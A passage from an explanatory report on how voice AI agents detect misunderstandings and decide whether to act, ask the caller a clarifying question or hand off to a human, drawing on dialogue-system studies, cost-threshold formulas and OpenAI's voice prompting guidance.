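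Accuracy overstated the predictor's usefulness. A version with 79.2% accuracy caught only half of the problematic calls, although about 80% of its warnings were right. It caught 64% of hang-ups and 59% of takeovers, but just 31% of calls in which the system completed the wrong task. Those calls most need a monitor because no one has hung up or taken over.

Walker and colleagues then trained a predictor on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls. It caught 85 of 108 wrong-task calls but also flagged 42 of 108 successful ones. At the original mix of calls, it would raise roughly 26 false alarms for every ten wrong-task calls it caught.

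### Which signals a speech language model still exposes

A cascade can still record most of what Walker and colleagues used, but a speech language model exposes less of it.

| AT&T signal | Availability with a speech language model |
|---|---|
| Length of the caller's speech, keypad presses | Available from the phone connection |
| Repeated questions and confirmations | Countable from the agent's own words |
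| Recognised words and their number | Available if the product provides a transcript, which may differ from what the model acted on |
| The task that the system chose | Often visible in its tool calls |
| Confidence in each task and the gap between the top two | Usually missing, so a separate classifier would have to estimate them |
| Estimated understanding of each utterance | Needs a new predictor, such as a probe if the company can read the model's hidden states |

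A company that rents a closed model doesn't get confidence scores, but it still has much of the conversation's history. It could train a monitor on that history and the outcomes of past calls.

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, built a monitor of this kind for text, using only the final outcome of each conversation as a label. It reached a maximum accuracy of 81% on customer-support conversations and 80% on appointment bookings, while a simpler predictor reached 70% and 69%. The monitor also made each decision 31 to 106 times faster than GPT-5.2 did when asked to judge the conversation so far, which would matter on a live call.

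Early warnings were scarce, however. Three language models reviewed the failed support conversations and rated only 4.7% of turns as highly relevant to the failure. The first such turn came, on average, 73% of the way through, and 84% of the way through for bookings. This doesn't contradict the AT&T result, since two exchanges could be a large part of those short calls. Operators can set Baidya and colleagues' monitor to alert earlier with some loss of accuracy, but no setting lets it use evidence that hasn't yet appeared in the conversation.

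### Anger as a trigger

Anger comes too late to be the main trigger for a handoff, though an agent shouldn't ignore a caller who is shouting. Callers get frustrated in response to an obstacle, so the agent has usually failed at least once before they show it. In the wings order, the caller's tone turned sharp two turns after the first strong evidence of a misunderstanding.

Many people never show that they have been misunderstood. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to classify 100,000 typed ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The share was still 50% in conversations with more than one user turn. Callers may complain more readily than people typing, but their silence is still weak evidence that an answer was right.

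Angry words are too rare to be a reliable sign of frustration. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' booking system looked for insults, profanity and other negative words. All its warnings were correct, but it found only about 1% of frustrated conversations. That is one or two out of roughly 180, too few for the perfect precision to mean much. When GPT-4o was given the whole conversation, it found 96% of the frustrated ones, and 74% of its warnings were correct. Its overall score (macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it was given only the last utterance. The earlier turns helped because frustration often appeared as a repeated request that the system had failed to meet.

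Tone of voice should help reveal a misunderstanding when the user's words are calm, but current models often fail to use it. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) played synthetic speech to eight models that take in audio. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled a mildly frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners judged a sample of neutral and frustrated clips correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so the problem is with milder frustration, which might have given an earlier warning.

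Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, found a similar problem in real follow-up calls between eye patients and a clinical voice agent. About 59% of patients' turns were only one or two words. Two patients both answered "Some of the time", but human annotators heard frustration in only one of them. Across 30 calls, patients gave 39 frustrated one-word replies, and each of five models caught only three or four of them from the transcript.

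Audio helped one model considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 when the researchers told it to listen to how patients spoke, compared with four under a neutral instruction, but it also flagged 77 one-word turns in which the patient was not frustrated. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, caught only four even when told to listen, so a company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

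Specialised emotion recognisers can lose accuracy on new speakers, which most callers would be. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retested published systems on speakers absent from their training data, and accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) reports a small test of 65 samples in which the models never correctly identified anger, fear or surprise. Their accuracy for each of those emotions was still 92% to 95%, because nearly all the samples contained something else. A supplier's accuracy figure could therefore be high even if its detector missed every angry caller.

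## Admitting confusion and asking the caller again

When an agent suspects that it has misunderstood, it can ask, "Sorry, could you repeat that?" In a 2005 experiment that compared ten responses, this one came ninth. It did much better when a person who could hear the caller decided when to use it, because repetition fixes only some kinds of problems.

### Six things an agent can say

Suppose a customer has said, "Can I get fifteen chicken wings and a cola, please?"

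| Response | Example | Added time | Can repair | Can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General request to repeat | "Sorry, could you say that again?" | 9 s | Words lost to a passing noise | A request the agent can't handle |
| Request for the missing word | "How many wings was that?" | 5 s | One unclear or dropped detail | An error elsewhere in the order |
| Choice between two readings | "Was that fifteen, one-five, or fifty, five-zero?" | 7 s | Confusion between similar words | A gap for which the agent has no good candidates |
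| Explicit confirmation | "Fifty wings, five-zero. Is that right?" | 6 s | An error the agent hasn't detected | An error the customer doesn't notice |
| Implicit confirmation | "Fifty wings. What would you like to drink?" | 1 s | The same, if the customer objects | An error the customer lets pass |
| Plain statement of a limit | "I don't have an allergen list, so I can't tell you." | 4 s | A made-up answer, by preventing it | The customer's need for an answer |

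The times are rough estimates. They assume that both sides speak 2.5 words a second and that the agent takes 2.5 seconds to respond to the customer's reply, which is close to the median wait in the freight test. The general request takes longest because the customer has to repeat the whole order.

The first three responses are clarifications, ordered from vague to specific, like the human sequence from "Huh?" to "You mean...?". A specific question is quicker and shows the customer which part of the order the agent understood. To ask one, the agent must identify which word is in doubt, so it needs a confidence score for each word instead of one for the whole utterance.

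The agent also has to notice a problem before it can ask for clarification. It can confirm every address or quantity by reading it back, however confident it is, so confirmation is the main defence against misunderstandings the software doesn't detect. This works only if the customer can hear the mistake. "Fifty wings" can sound like "fifteen wings" to the customer too, which is why the example adds the digits.

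Implicit confirmation takes little time, but it is risky when the agent has the order wrong. The customer then has to answer a question about drinks with "No, fifteen", and the agent has to recognise that as a correction to the wings. The train information system TOOT had no way to recognise such corrections, and the agent in the six-turn order treated the correction as fifteen more wings.

### Ten responses in a room-booking system

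In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) had 46 people phone RoomLine, a system that booked conference rooms on a university campus. Each caller attempted up to ten bookings. For one group, RoomLine chose at random among ten responses whenever it failed to understand the caller. For the other group, a person listening to the call chose the response within a second or two, while the callers believed they were talking only to software.

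A response counted as a recovery if RoomLine correctly understood the next thing the caller said. These are the rates when it chose at random:

| Response to a non-understanding | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Give a long help message with sample answers | 58.5% |
| Give sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Ask the original question again | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and give sample answers | 48.6% |
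| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the original question in more detail | 37.7% |
| Say only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The differences within the top three and within the bottom four could be due to chance, but the gap between those groups is real. If RoomLine couldn't tell whether a caller wanted a small or large room, for instance, it moved on by suggesting a particular room, so the caller didn't have to keep answering a question that was already going badly.

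The recovery rate doesn't reflect two limits of moving on. Moving on requires another way to reach the same goal, which RoomLine had only at some points in a call. The rate also counts a recovery when the system understands the next reply, even if it never learns the detail it missed, and some details are essential, such as how many wings a restaurant needs to cook for an order.

Asking for a repeat did badly partly because many failures weren't caused by noise. Speech recognition caused 62% of the non-understandings, and most of the rest came from requests that RoomLine couldn't handle or wording it didn't know. It understood "cancel reservation" but not "erase reservation", so repeating the second phrase wouldn't have helped, however clearly the caller spoke. Also, only 31% of callers used the same words again when asked to repeat.

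The person choosing responses could hear whether a door had slammed or the caller had asked for something impossible. When that person chose the response, asking the caller to repeat succeeded 53.0% of the time, up from 33.7%. It was the only one of the ten responses with a statistically clear improvement, and the one the person used most. Modern language models would understand "erase reservation", so the mix of failures has changed since 2005, but the reason for matching the question to the cause still holds.

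Better responses helped the callers who struggled most. Non-native English speakers completed 57.4% of their bookings when a person chose the responses, compared with 31.6% when the software chose at random. Native speakers completed 85.2% either way. Because the person heard the speech directly, the result shows that better choices exist but not that software can make them.

Bohus and Rudnicky also estimated that the chance of a successful booking falls from 90% to 52% when non-understandings rise from 10% to 30% of a caller's turns. In their model, a misunderstanding did 2.24 times as much damage as a non-understanding.

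RoomLine, a cautious agent, rejected any interpretation whose confidence was too low and treated it as a non-understanding. It rejected 7.1% of turns this way. About 40% of the rejected interpretations were right, but the other 60% would have become misunderstandings. Because a misunderstanding was more than twice as harmful as a non-understanding, the errors that RoomLine avoided outweighed the needless questions.

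### What people do with garbled words

A person who reads a bad transcript doesn't always admit confusion. Skantze (2007), in *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, paired 16 Swedish speakers and had one member of each pair guide the other around a simulated campus. The guide could not hear the walker and saw only a speech recogniser's output, with lower-confidence words in paler type. The walker heard the guide's voice through a device that distorted it. Each pair did five tasks, and both people knew about this setup.

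The recogniser got about 42% of words wrong, yet the pairs finished 80% of the tasks within the ten-minute limit. The guides seldom acted on a wrong interpretation, because they were good at telling which words to trust. When they understood nothing useful, they were about equally likely to say so or ask again, to give new directions, or to ask a question about where the walker was.

In one exchange, a guide asked whether the walker could see a wooden house and got back "yes crossing address now". The guide then asked about a restaurant sign that would confirm the same position, instead of asking the walker to repeat the answer. Questions like this led to significantly fewer non-understandings in the next reply. Admitting confusion and giving new directions brought no such improvement. The replies to the position questions weren't shorter, so Skantze suggests that the questions helped by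 steering walkers towards words the recogniser knew.

After each task, the walkers rated how well the pair had done. They gave lower ratings when the task took longer and when the guide had admitted confusion more often. The recogniser's error rate and the total number of non-understandings had no separate effect on the ratings. In interviews, the walkers said the guide had almost always understood them, although the guide often had not.

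This is the best evidence here against admitting confusion, but it is limited. The analysis treated 40 tasks by eight pairs as 40 independent cases. The guides also chose their own strategies, so they may have admitted confusion mostly when a task was already going badly. Their alternative to admitting it depended on a map that let them test a guess. Skantze accepts that an agent may have to admit the problem when it needs one specific word. Skantze also describes later experiments in which people asked for clarification much more when taking dictation, which is closer to taking a delivery address, than when solving a problem together.

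### Asking for only the missing words

Parashar and colleagues built a system, PARDON, that asks the speaker to repeat a few words instead of the whole sentence. It uses their trained scorer, which estimates whether clearer audio would correct each token. For each token, PARDON calculates the number of errors that a repetition should fix:

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the probability of an error that clearer audio would fix, d is the probability that such an error consists of dropped words, and ℓ is the expected number of dropped words. If e is 0.6, d is 0.5 and ℓ is 2, a repetition should fix 0.9 errors on average. The formula gives extra weight to places where the recogniser may have dropped several words, as it did with "five hundred" in the freight test.

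PARDON then sets a penalty for each interruption and for each word the speaker has to repeat. It asks the speaker to repeat a stretch of speech when the expected number of errors fixed is greater than the total penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an interruption and 0.1 for each repeated word. PARDON wouldn't ask about a single word with 0.9 expected errors, because the penalty would be 1.1. It would ask about three neighbouring words with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 expected errors, which add up to 1.7, more than the penalty of 1.3.

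The question quotes the words on either side of the gap. For the wings order, it would be "I didn't catch what you said between 'get' and 'wings'. Could you repeat it?" A language model then puts the answer into the transcript and can change only the words the speaker was asked about.

The team tested PARDON on meetings recorded with distant microphones, where the recogniser's error rate was 30%. PARDON removed 23% of the word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the repetitions, and 16% when they came from the participants' own close-up microphones. That would leave roughly 23 or 25 errors per 100 words. The close-up recordings helped less, probably because they also picked up hesitations and other people talking. At dinner parties, where the error rate was 64%, PARDON removed 18% of the errors with the synthetic voice and 13% with the close-up recordings.

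These gains required frequent interruptions. The team measured the burden on the speaker as the number of interruptions per minute plus a twentieth of the number of repeated words. The meeting results were for a burden of 6, or about five interruptions a minute. The families and friends in Dingemanse and colleagues' recordings asked for a repair once every 1.4 minutes, so PARDON would interrupt about seven times as often. A language model that corrected the transcript by comparing the recogniser's best guesses removed 6% of the errors without interrupting anyone.

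A phone agent should need to ask fewer questions because the caller is closer to the microphone. It could also ask only about the words that affect the outcome. PARDON counts a wrong "fifteen" and a wrong "the" as one error each, but only the wrong "fifteen" changes the order.

No live speaker has answered PARDON's questions, and a real person might paraphrase, correct half of the phrase or add something new. The test also assumed that the repetition would be clearer than the original, but a caller beside a busy road will usually repeat the word over the same noise. People who correct a machine also often exaggerate their speech, which made TOOT's recognition worse. The 16% may therefore be optimistic for real calls.

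### When repeating won't help

If a customer asks about sesame and the agent has no allergen list, it can admit that it doesn't know or offer the next best thing. Khan and Sarikaya studied this choice in Cortana, then Microsoft's assistant, in *Making Personal Digital Assistants Aware of What They Do Not Know* (2016). Using 318,100 spoken requests for which Cortana had no answer, they compared showing web results with having Cortana say that it hadn't understood and offer to search.

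Human judges compared the two fallbacks for 2,500 requests and preferred admitting the limit 51.0% of the time. Searching only when the recogniser's confidence was high matched the judges' choice 59.8% of the time. A classifier with about 75 features, including the recogniser's scores, the wording of the request and the task Cortana predicted the user wanted, matched it 72.0% of the time.

The recogniser's confidence wasn't enough to decide whether to search the web. Cortana transcribed "Can Android use Cortana?" correctly with a confidence of only 0.24, so a search would have helped. It transcribed "Set my alarm to 6:30 in the morning" as "30 in the morning" with a confidence of 0.65, and a search for that would have been pointless. The classifier could use the fact that the second phrase looked like a command.

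The paper's other measure, which is less favourable to the classifier, counts a search as the right choice if the user clicked on a result. Users did so for 30.9% of the requests. The paper gives 60.1% accuracy for always admitting the limit, but its counts give 69.1%, so 60.1% looks like a misprint. The best classifier scored 65.5%. By this measure, Cortana would have been right more often if it had always admitted its limits, although people who wanted web results would have had to accept its offer to search before seeing them.

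Newer language models can produce a much wider range of responses, but they seldom admit a limit without prompting. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,832 typed questions from real Google searches, over half of them ambiguous. By default, the models usually picked one meaning and answered, and they rarely asked for clarification or abstained.

The team then sampled ten answers from each model, showed them to the same model and told it to ask for clarification if the answers reflected different meanings of the question, abstain if they gave conflicting facts, and answer if they agreed. Another model played the user and replied to any clarifying questions. With the best instructions for each model, accuracy rose from 40.1% to 63.8% for Qwen3-14B and from 59.1% to 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures exclude questions on which a model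 abstained, so part of the gain comes from skipping hard ones.

Clarification helped only the models that could answer the clarified question. When the researchers replaced ambiguous questions with clear ones, Gemini's accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points, but the smaller Qwen3-8B's rose by less than one. Baan and colleagues found that models still had trouble telling when to ask for clarification and when to abstain. If a voice agent asks when it should abstain, the caller answers a question and then learns that the agent couldn't have helped anyway. Voice agents can also mishear callers, which typed questions can't test.

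### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target, so a model may fall short of it.

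The advice for voice is much more concrete. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* gives developers sample instructions for an agent that hears unclear audio:

- Ask a short clarification question, and don't use the same one twice.
- Don't guess missing words, call a tool or spend time reasoning about what the caller might have said.
- If a number has two plausible readings, offer both and ask for it digit by digit.
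- If the sound is a television or a side conversation, stay silent and keep listening.

The ban on reasoning makes sense on a phone call, because several seconds of reasoning can't recover a missing digit, but asking the caller might. But the guide also tells the model to treat audio as unclear whenever it is unsure of the exact words. An agent that followed this rule literally would ask the caller to repeat a mumbled "please". The same guide warns that this model follows instructions more literally than earlier ones, so a developer would do better to limit the rule to words that affect the task.

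These rules work only if the model notices that the audio is unclear. To catch misunderstandings it doesn't notice, the guide has the agent confirm what it heard. The agent should read back account numbers one digit at a time before using them, because reading the number as a whole can hide an error. If the caller corrects one digit, the agent should read back the entire number again. It should also confirm purchases, cancellations and account changes, but not harmless lookups such as an order's status.

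The guide applies the same idea when a lookup fails. The agent should read back the number it used and ask whether any part is wrong before asking for a different number. A caller who gave the right number then only has to correct a misheard digit instead of looking for another document.

OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* says that the full-duplex GPT-Live voice model should ask any brief question it needs to understand the request before it involves the reasoning model, and must not guess the result while it waits. The developer's own software checks that the caller has given any required confirmation before an action goes ahead. This check is the strongest safeguard because it doesn't depend on the voice model following its instructions.

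Small changes in wording can affect how well such instructions work. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide*, written for earlier models, reports that replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved how the model handled noisy speech. A company that copies these rules still has to test them on its own calls.

### Whether admitting confusion costs trust

Callers may lose faith in an agent that keeps saying it doesn't understand. Skantze's ratings support this, and Khan and Sarikaya warn that either of Cortana's fallbacks could damage trust if it appeared at the wrong time. But the realistic alternative to admitting confusion is often a confident mistake. Skantze's guides avoided both because they could usually tell which words were right, but the confidence scores of current recognisers are far less dependable than the guides' judgement.

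The harm from confident mistakes is better documented than their effect on trust. Misunderstandings harmed RoomLine's bookings more than twice as much as non-understandings did. In the 2018 study of medical questions, wrong answers led some people to choose potentially fatal actions. Neither Bohus and Rudnicky nor Skantze compared callers' trust after an admitted error with their trust after a confident wrong answer.

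Satisfaction scores can't settle the matter either. RoomLine's non-native callers gave it the same average rating, 2.67 out of 7, whether they completed a third of their bookings or more than half. There were only 12 of these callers, so the study could have missed a real difference. Drive-thru shoppers gave the agent high marks even though it got orders wrong. A rating taken at the end of a call favours a confident agent, because the caller may not have found the mistake yet. It would be fairer to ask callers again after the food has arrived or the appointment has taken place.

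Until someone runs that test, the safest way to limit the loss of trust is for the agent to say specifically what it is unsure about. An agent that asks "Was that fifteen wings or fifty?" admits as much doubt as one that says "Sorry, I didn't understand", but it also shows the customer that it heard the rest, and the customer can answer in one word.

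## Choosing between acting, asking and handing off

Even a question the customer can answer in one word becomes a nuisance if the agent asks it about every item. Whether to ask depends on how likely the agent is to be right and how serious a mistake would be, and simple arithmetic can combine the two.

### When a question is worth its cost

Chow's rule (1970) applies to software that sorts things into categories and can decline to choose. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong choice and c for declining, the software should choose only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which requires a probability above 0.8. The estimate only has to fall on the correct side of that threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice.

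The caller is still waiting when a voice agent declines to choose, so Latif and colleagues adapted the rule to compare acting with asking. Let p be the chance that the agent's interpretation is right. The agent estimates p from signals such as word confidence or a probe. A successful action gains G, a wrong one loses C, and a question loses k because it takes up the caller's time and patience.

On average, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C. Asking is worth G − k, assuming that the answer always settles the matter. Acting is at least as good when

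pG − (1 − p)C ≥ G − k

which simplifies to (1 − p)(G + C) ≤ k. A mistake costs C and also forfeits G, so the left side is the expected loss from acting. The agent should act only if that loss is no greater than the price of a question:

p ≥ 1 − k/(G + C)

Suppose G is 1 and k is 0.1. If the harm from adding a wrong burger is 1, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 95% sure. If the harm from a wrong payment is 19, the threshold is 99.5%. An agent that is 97% sure should therefore add the burger but check before taking the payment.

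The rule depends on an accurate p. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that Chow's rule assumes confidence scores are true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Suppose an agent is 97% confident about its burger orders but gets only 77% of them right. It acts without asking, and each order is worth 0.54 on average, instead of the 0.90 it would have been worth if the agent had asked.

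For payments, even a small error in p matters. A company would need the outcomes of well over a thousand similar payments to tell a mistake rate of one in 100 from one in 200. Confirming every payment is simpler. When Latif and colleagues simulated an agent facing only two levels of risk, confirming every high-risk action was the best of the policies they compared.

If a company doesn't set a threshold for handing off, the language model's own threshold applies. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight text models by having them make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act or escalate to a person. Each model also saw how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted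 its threshold.

Telling the models the penalties for wrong actions and for escalating helped some more than others. When a wrong action was penalized four times as heavily as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without knowing the penalties and 63.9% when the prompt stated them. It reached 78.8% only when it could also reason at length, which a voice agent seldom has time to do. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with stated penalties and lengthy reasoning. Newer models may do better, but separate software can apply the threshold without a delay for reasoning.

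### Adding a person to the rule

Latif and colleagues have a version of the rule for questions that sometimes fail. If a question works with probability q and the agent otherwise stays silent, acting on weaker evidence makes sense because asking may lead to no service at all. With q = 0.7 and a penalty of 0.5 for leaving a request unanswered, the threshold for acting in the burger example drops from 0.95 to 0.725.

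An agent that can hand off has a better fallback than silence. The extension below is an illustration and isn't part of Latif and colleagues' article. Suppose a person always gets the request right, at a cost h that covers the worker's time and the caller's wait. Handing off immediately costs h. Asking first costs k, plus h whenever the question fails. Asking first is cheaper when

k + (1 − q)h < h, or q > k/h

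With k = 0.1, the comparison looks like this:

| Cost of a handoff (h) | Chance that the question works (q) | Expected cost of asking first | Cost of handing off now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.40 | Ask |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Hand off |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.80 | Ask |

When h is 0.4, the agent should ask only if q is above 0.25. A long queue that doubles h lowers this threshold to 0.125, so one more question can be worth asking even if it will probably fail.

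If the agent is 52% sure of "fifty wings" and a mistake costs 1, acting has an expected loss of 0.96, far higher than asking or handing off. With q = 0.7 and h = 0.4, the agent should act only if p is at least 0.89.

The agent should estimate q from the current call. If Emma has already failed twice to understand a patient's accent, q is much lower for that patient than for the average caller, and an agent that used the average would keep asking the patient to repeat things. The penalty for asking another question can also rise as the patient loses patience. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, q has to exceed 0.5 to justify asking.

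### When a failed question goes unnoticed

The extension assumes that the agent can tell when a question has failed. In practice, it may mishear the answer and carry on. If e is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer as right, asking first costs

k + e(G + C) + (1 − q − e)h

With q = 0.7, h = 0.4 and e = 0.01, that comes to 0.24 for the burger and 0.42 for the payment. The figure for handing off is 0.40, so a 1% chance of an unnoticed error is enough to make a handoff the better choice for the payment. The agent can lower e by reading the answer back, but that adds another turn. The comparison ignores that a worker can mishear too.

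Nor does a person always succeed, especially late in a conversation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied text chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. Workers supervised an AI agent and could take over at any time, and a monitoring program alerted them to trouble. The team compared 11,069 of these chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish:

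| What happened in the AI chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who returned with the same issue | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Monitor flagged frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over before any alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
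| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear difference | −0.86 |

Workers who took over after a frustration alert also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to those alerts coming later in the chat, when workers may have thought it was too late to help. But the frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with, and matching the chats on twelve recorded characteristics can't rule that out.

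If delay does make the worker's job harder, a failed question does harm beyond k. Suppose it makes the handoff that follows worse by d. The agent should then ask only if q is above (k + d)/(h + d). With k and d both 0.1 and h = 0.4, the minimum q rises from 0.25 to 0.40, so the agent should give up on questions sooner.

### Transfers that depend on the queue

Microsoft researchers Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied a similar choice in *Complementary computing*, using about 60,000 logged calls to VoiceDialer, which connected callers to people in the company's directory of over 20,000 names. The software found the right person in 45% of calls. Callers asked for a receptionist in 25% and hung up in 13%. In the rest, VoiceDialer transferred the call itself, either because it had made too many mistakes (12%) or because it inferred that the name wasn't in the directory (6%).

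VoiceDialer let a call run for up to four steps or a fixed number of mistakes before transferring it to a receptionist, however busy the receptionists were. Horvitz and Paek wanted to transfer callers earlier if they were likely to fail, so they trained models to predict the call's outcome at each step. The models used the prompts so far, the caller's key presses, the spread of the recogniser's confidence scores and how often the same name appeared among the recogniser's candidates.

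| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes predicted correctly | 86% | 77% | 69% | 81% |
| Gain over always guessing the most common outcome | 17 points | 15 points | 19 points | 23 points |

Other models predicted how long the call would last for each outcome. The policy combined these predictions with the current wait for a receptionist and chose whichever route should take less time. In simplified form, suppose that the software needs r more seconds and succeeds with probability s, and that the wait is w seconds. Staying with the software takes r + (1 − s)w on average, so a transfer is faster when

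s < r/w

This is the same comparison of q with k/h, but it counts only time. If the software needs 15 more seconds and the wait for a human is 20 seconds, it should keep the caller only if its chance of success is above 75%. If the wait is 60 seconds, any chance above 25% is enough.

Horvitz and Paek tested the policy by replaying logged calls with waits of zero to 120 seconds. With no wait, the policy transferred every caller immediately, and the share of early transfers fell along an S-shaped curve as the wait grew. On average, the policy saved time for callers who had eventually reached a receptionist under the fixed rule. With waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, it also shortened the average call and made call lengths more consistent. The saving depended on the wait, and with a weaker predictor it varied more from call to call as waits grew.

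The simulations probably overstate the policy's benefits. The analyses of early transfers covered only calls that had ended with a receptionist, about 2,100 to 2,200 in the larger comparison, so they left out callers whom the software would have served but the policy would have sent to the queue. The simulations also kept the wait the same however many people the policy transferred. That assumption can't hold when the wait is zero, because the receptionists would then receive every call.

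Paek and Horvitz had already addressed the effect on the queue in *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (2004), which combined predictions of failure with models of call volume and service time. They tested this method on logged calls too, so the results show how the policy would have performed, but not how callers would have reacted. Such a model can also help a company decide how many receptionists it needs at busy times.

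Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue directly in the threshold. Their system sends a language model's answer to an expert if

accuracy < 1 − M/(cost of an error)

M is the total penalty for one more referral, including the delay it causes for later cases. If the penalty for an error is 10 and M is 1, the system refers any answer with less than a 90% chance of being correct. If a backlog raises M to 4, it refers only those with less than a 60% chance. In the paper's tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account mattered a great deal when experts couldn't keep up with referrals, but made no difference when they cleared each one before the next question.

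Saketos and colleagues also address a problem for any company that learns from its handoffs. An expert checks only the answers the system refers, so nobody finds out whether the accepted ones were right. If the system overestimates its accuracy on a certain kind of answer, it stops referring those answers and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far and refers more cases until it has enough feedback. The researchers tested it on the assumption that experts are always right.

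### Speech that isn't meant for the agent

Latif and colleagues account for errors like the Diet Coke from the next lane by defining p as the chance that the speech was meant for the agent, the speaker had the authority to make the request, and the agent understood it correctly. If each condition is 95% likely and they are independent, p is only 0.86, too low even for the burger. If they aren't independent, p still can't be higher than the probability of the least likely condition.

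Asking is also a mistake if the speaker was talking to someone else. Under Latif and colleagues' formula, the agent should stay silent if the chance that it is being addressed is below k/(G + M), where M is the penalty for ignoring a real request. With k = 0.1, G = 1 and M = 0.5, the threshold is about 7%. They recommend a higher threshold because questioning a bystander is also awkward.

The team tested this on recordings from smart glasses, with 582 clips of side talk (speech not meant for the agent) and 500 valid requests. Qwen2-Audio proposed an action, and a separate program called a gate decided whether to allow it, ask a question or stay silent. The team tuned the gates on 30% of the recordings and tested them on the rest.

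| | Side talk acted on | Valid requests served | Recordings with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio without a gate | 41.2% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Gate using only word confidence | 36.5% | 79.0% | 24.7% |
| Best prompt, no gate | 19.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
| Gate using the threshold rule | 8.6% | 84.2% | 34.1% |
| Gate using tuned "fuzzy" rules | 7.9% | 84.6% | 33.4% |

With every gate that estimated from the audio whether speech was meant for the agent, the agent acted on 7% to 10% of side talk and served 83% to 85% of valid requests. The threshold rule did about as well as the fuzzy rules, which combine graded judgements such as "probably the right speaker". When the fuzzy gate used a transcript instead, the agent acted on 21.6% of side talk. A cascade would therefore need to pass on more than text.

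The team calculated the figures for valid requests as if every question succeeds, because the recordings contain no answers. If 80% succeed, the fuzzy gate serves 79.0% of valid requests. The gates asked a question in about a quarter of valid requests and interrupted over a third of the side talk. When the team weighted each interruption as heavily as a wrong low-risk action, the fuzzy gate only tied with the best prompt. The models were fairly small, and none of the tests involved a phone line or a handoff to a person.

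### When expected cost should not decide alone

In one of Latif and colleagues' simulations, a search for the highest expected utility produced a gate that never acted and asked a question 78% of the time. Few people would want to use an agent with that gate. Some calls also need a fixed rule because the expected-utility calculation depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well enough.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to missing an emergency and 0.4 to an unneeded transfer. A transfer is then worthwhile if the chance of an emergency is above 0.0004, or one in 2,500, and none of the confidence scores covered so far has proved reliable at that level. A long queue also raises h, which favours asking another question even when a caller with chest pain can't wait. Certain words or symptoms should therefore trigger an immediate handoff, and the caller should go to the front of the queue. If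 nobody can answer, the agent should tell the caller to ring the emergency services.

The agent should get explicit confirmation before any irreversible action, however confident it is. It should also wait until the caller has finished speaking. In Latif and colleagues' simulation, an agent that acted as soon as it could carried out the uncorrected version of 38.6% of high-risk requests in which the caller changed their mind midway. Waiting for the end of high-risk requests cut this to 2.4% and added an average of 0.44 seconds per request. If the caller can't confirm and no worker is free, the agent should leave the money where it is and arrange a callback.

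A direct request for a person should also override the calculation. The caller has already decided they would rather wait than answer another question, and can judge better than the agent which is worse for them. The agent can say how long the queue is and offer to keep helping, but it shouldn't make the caller ask twice.

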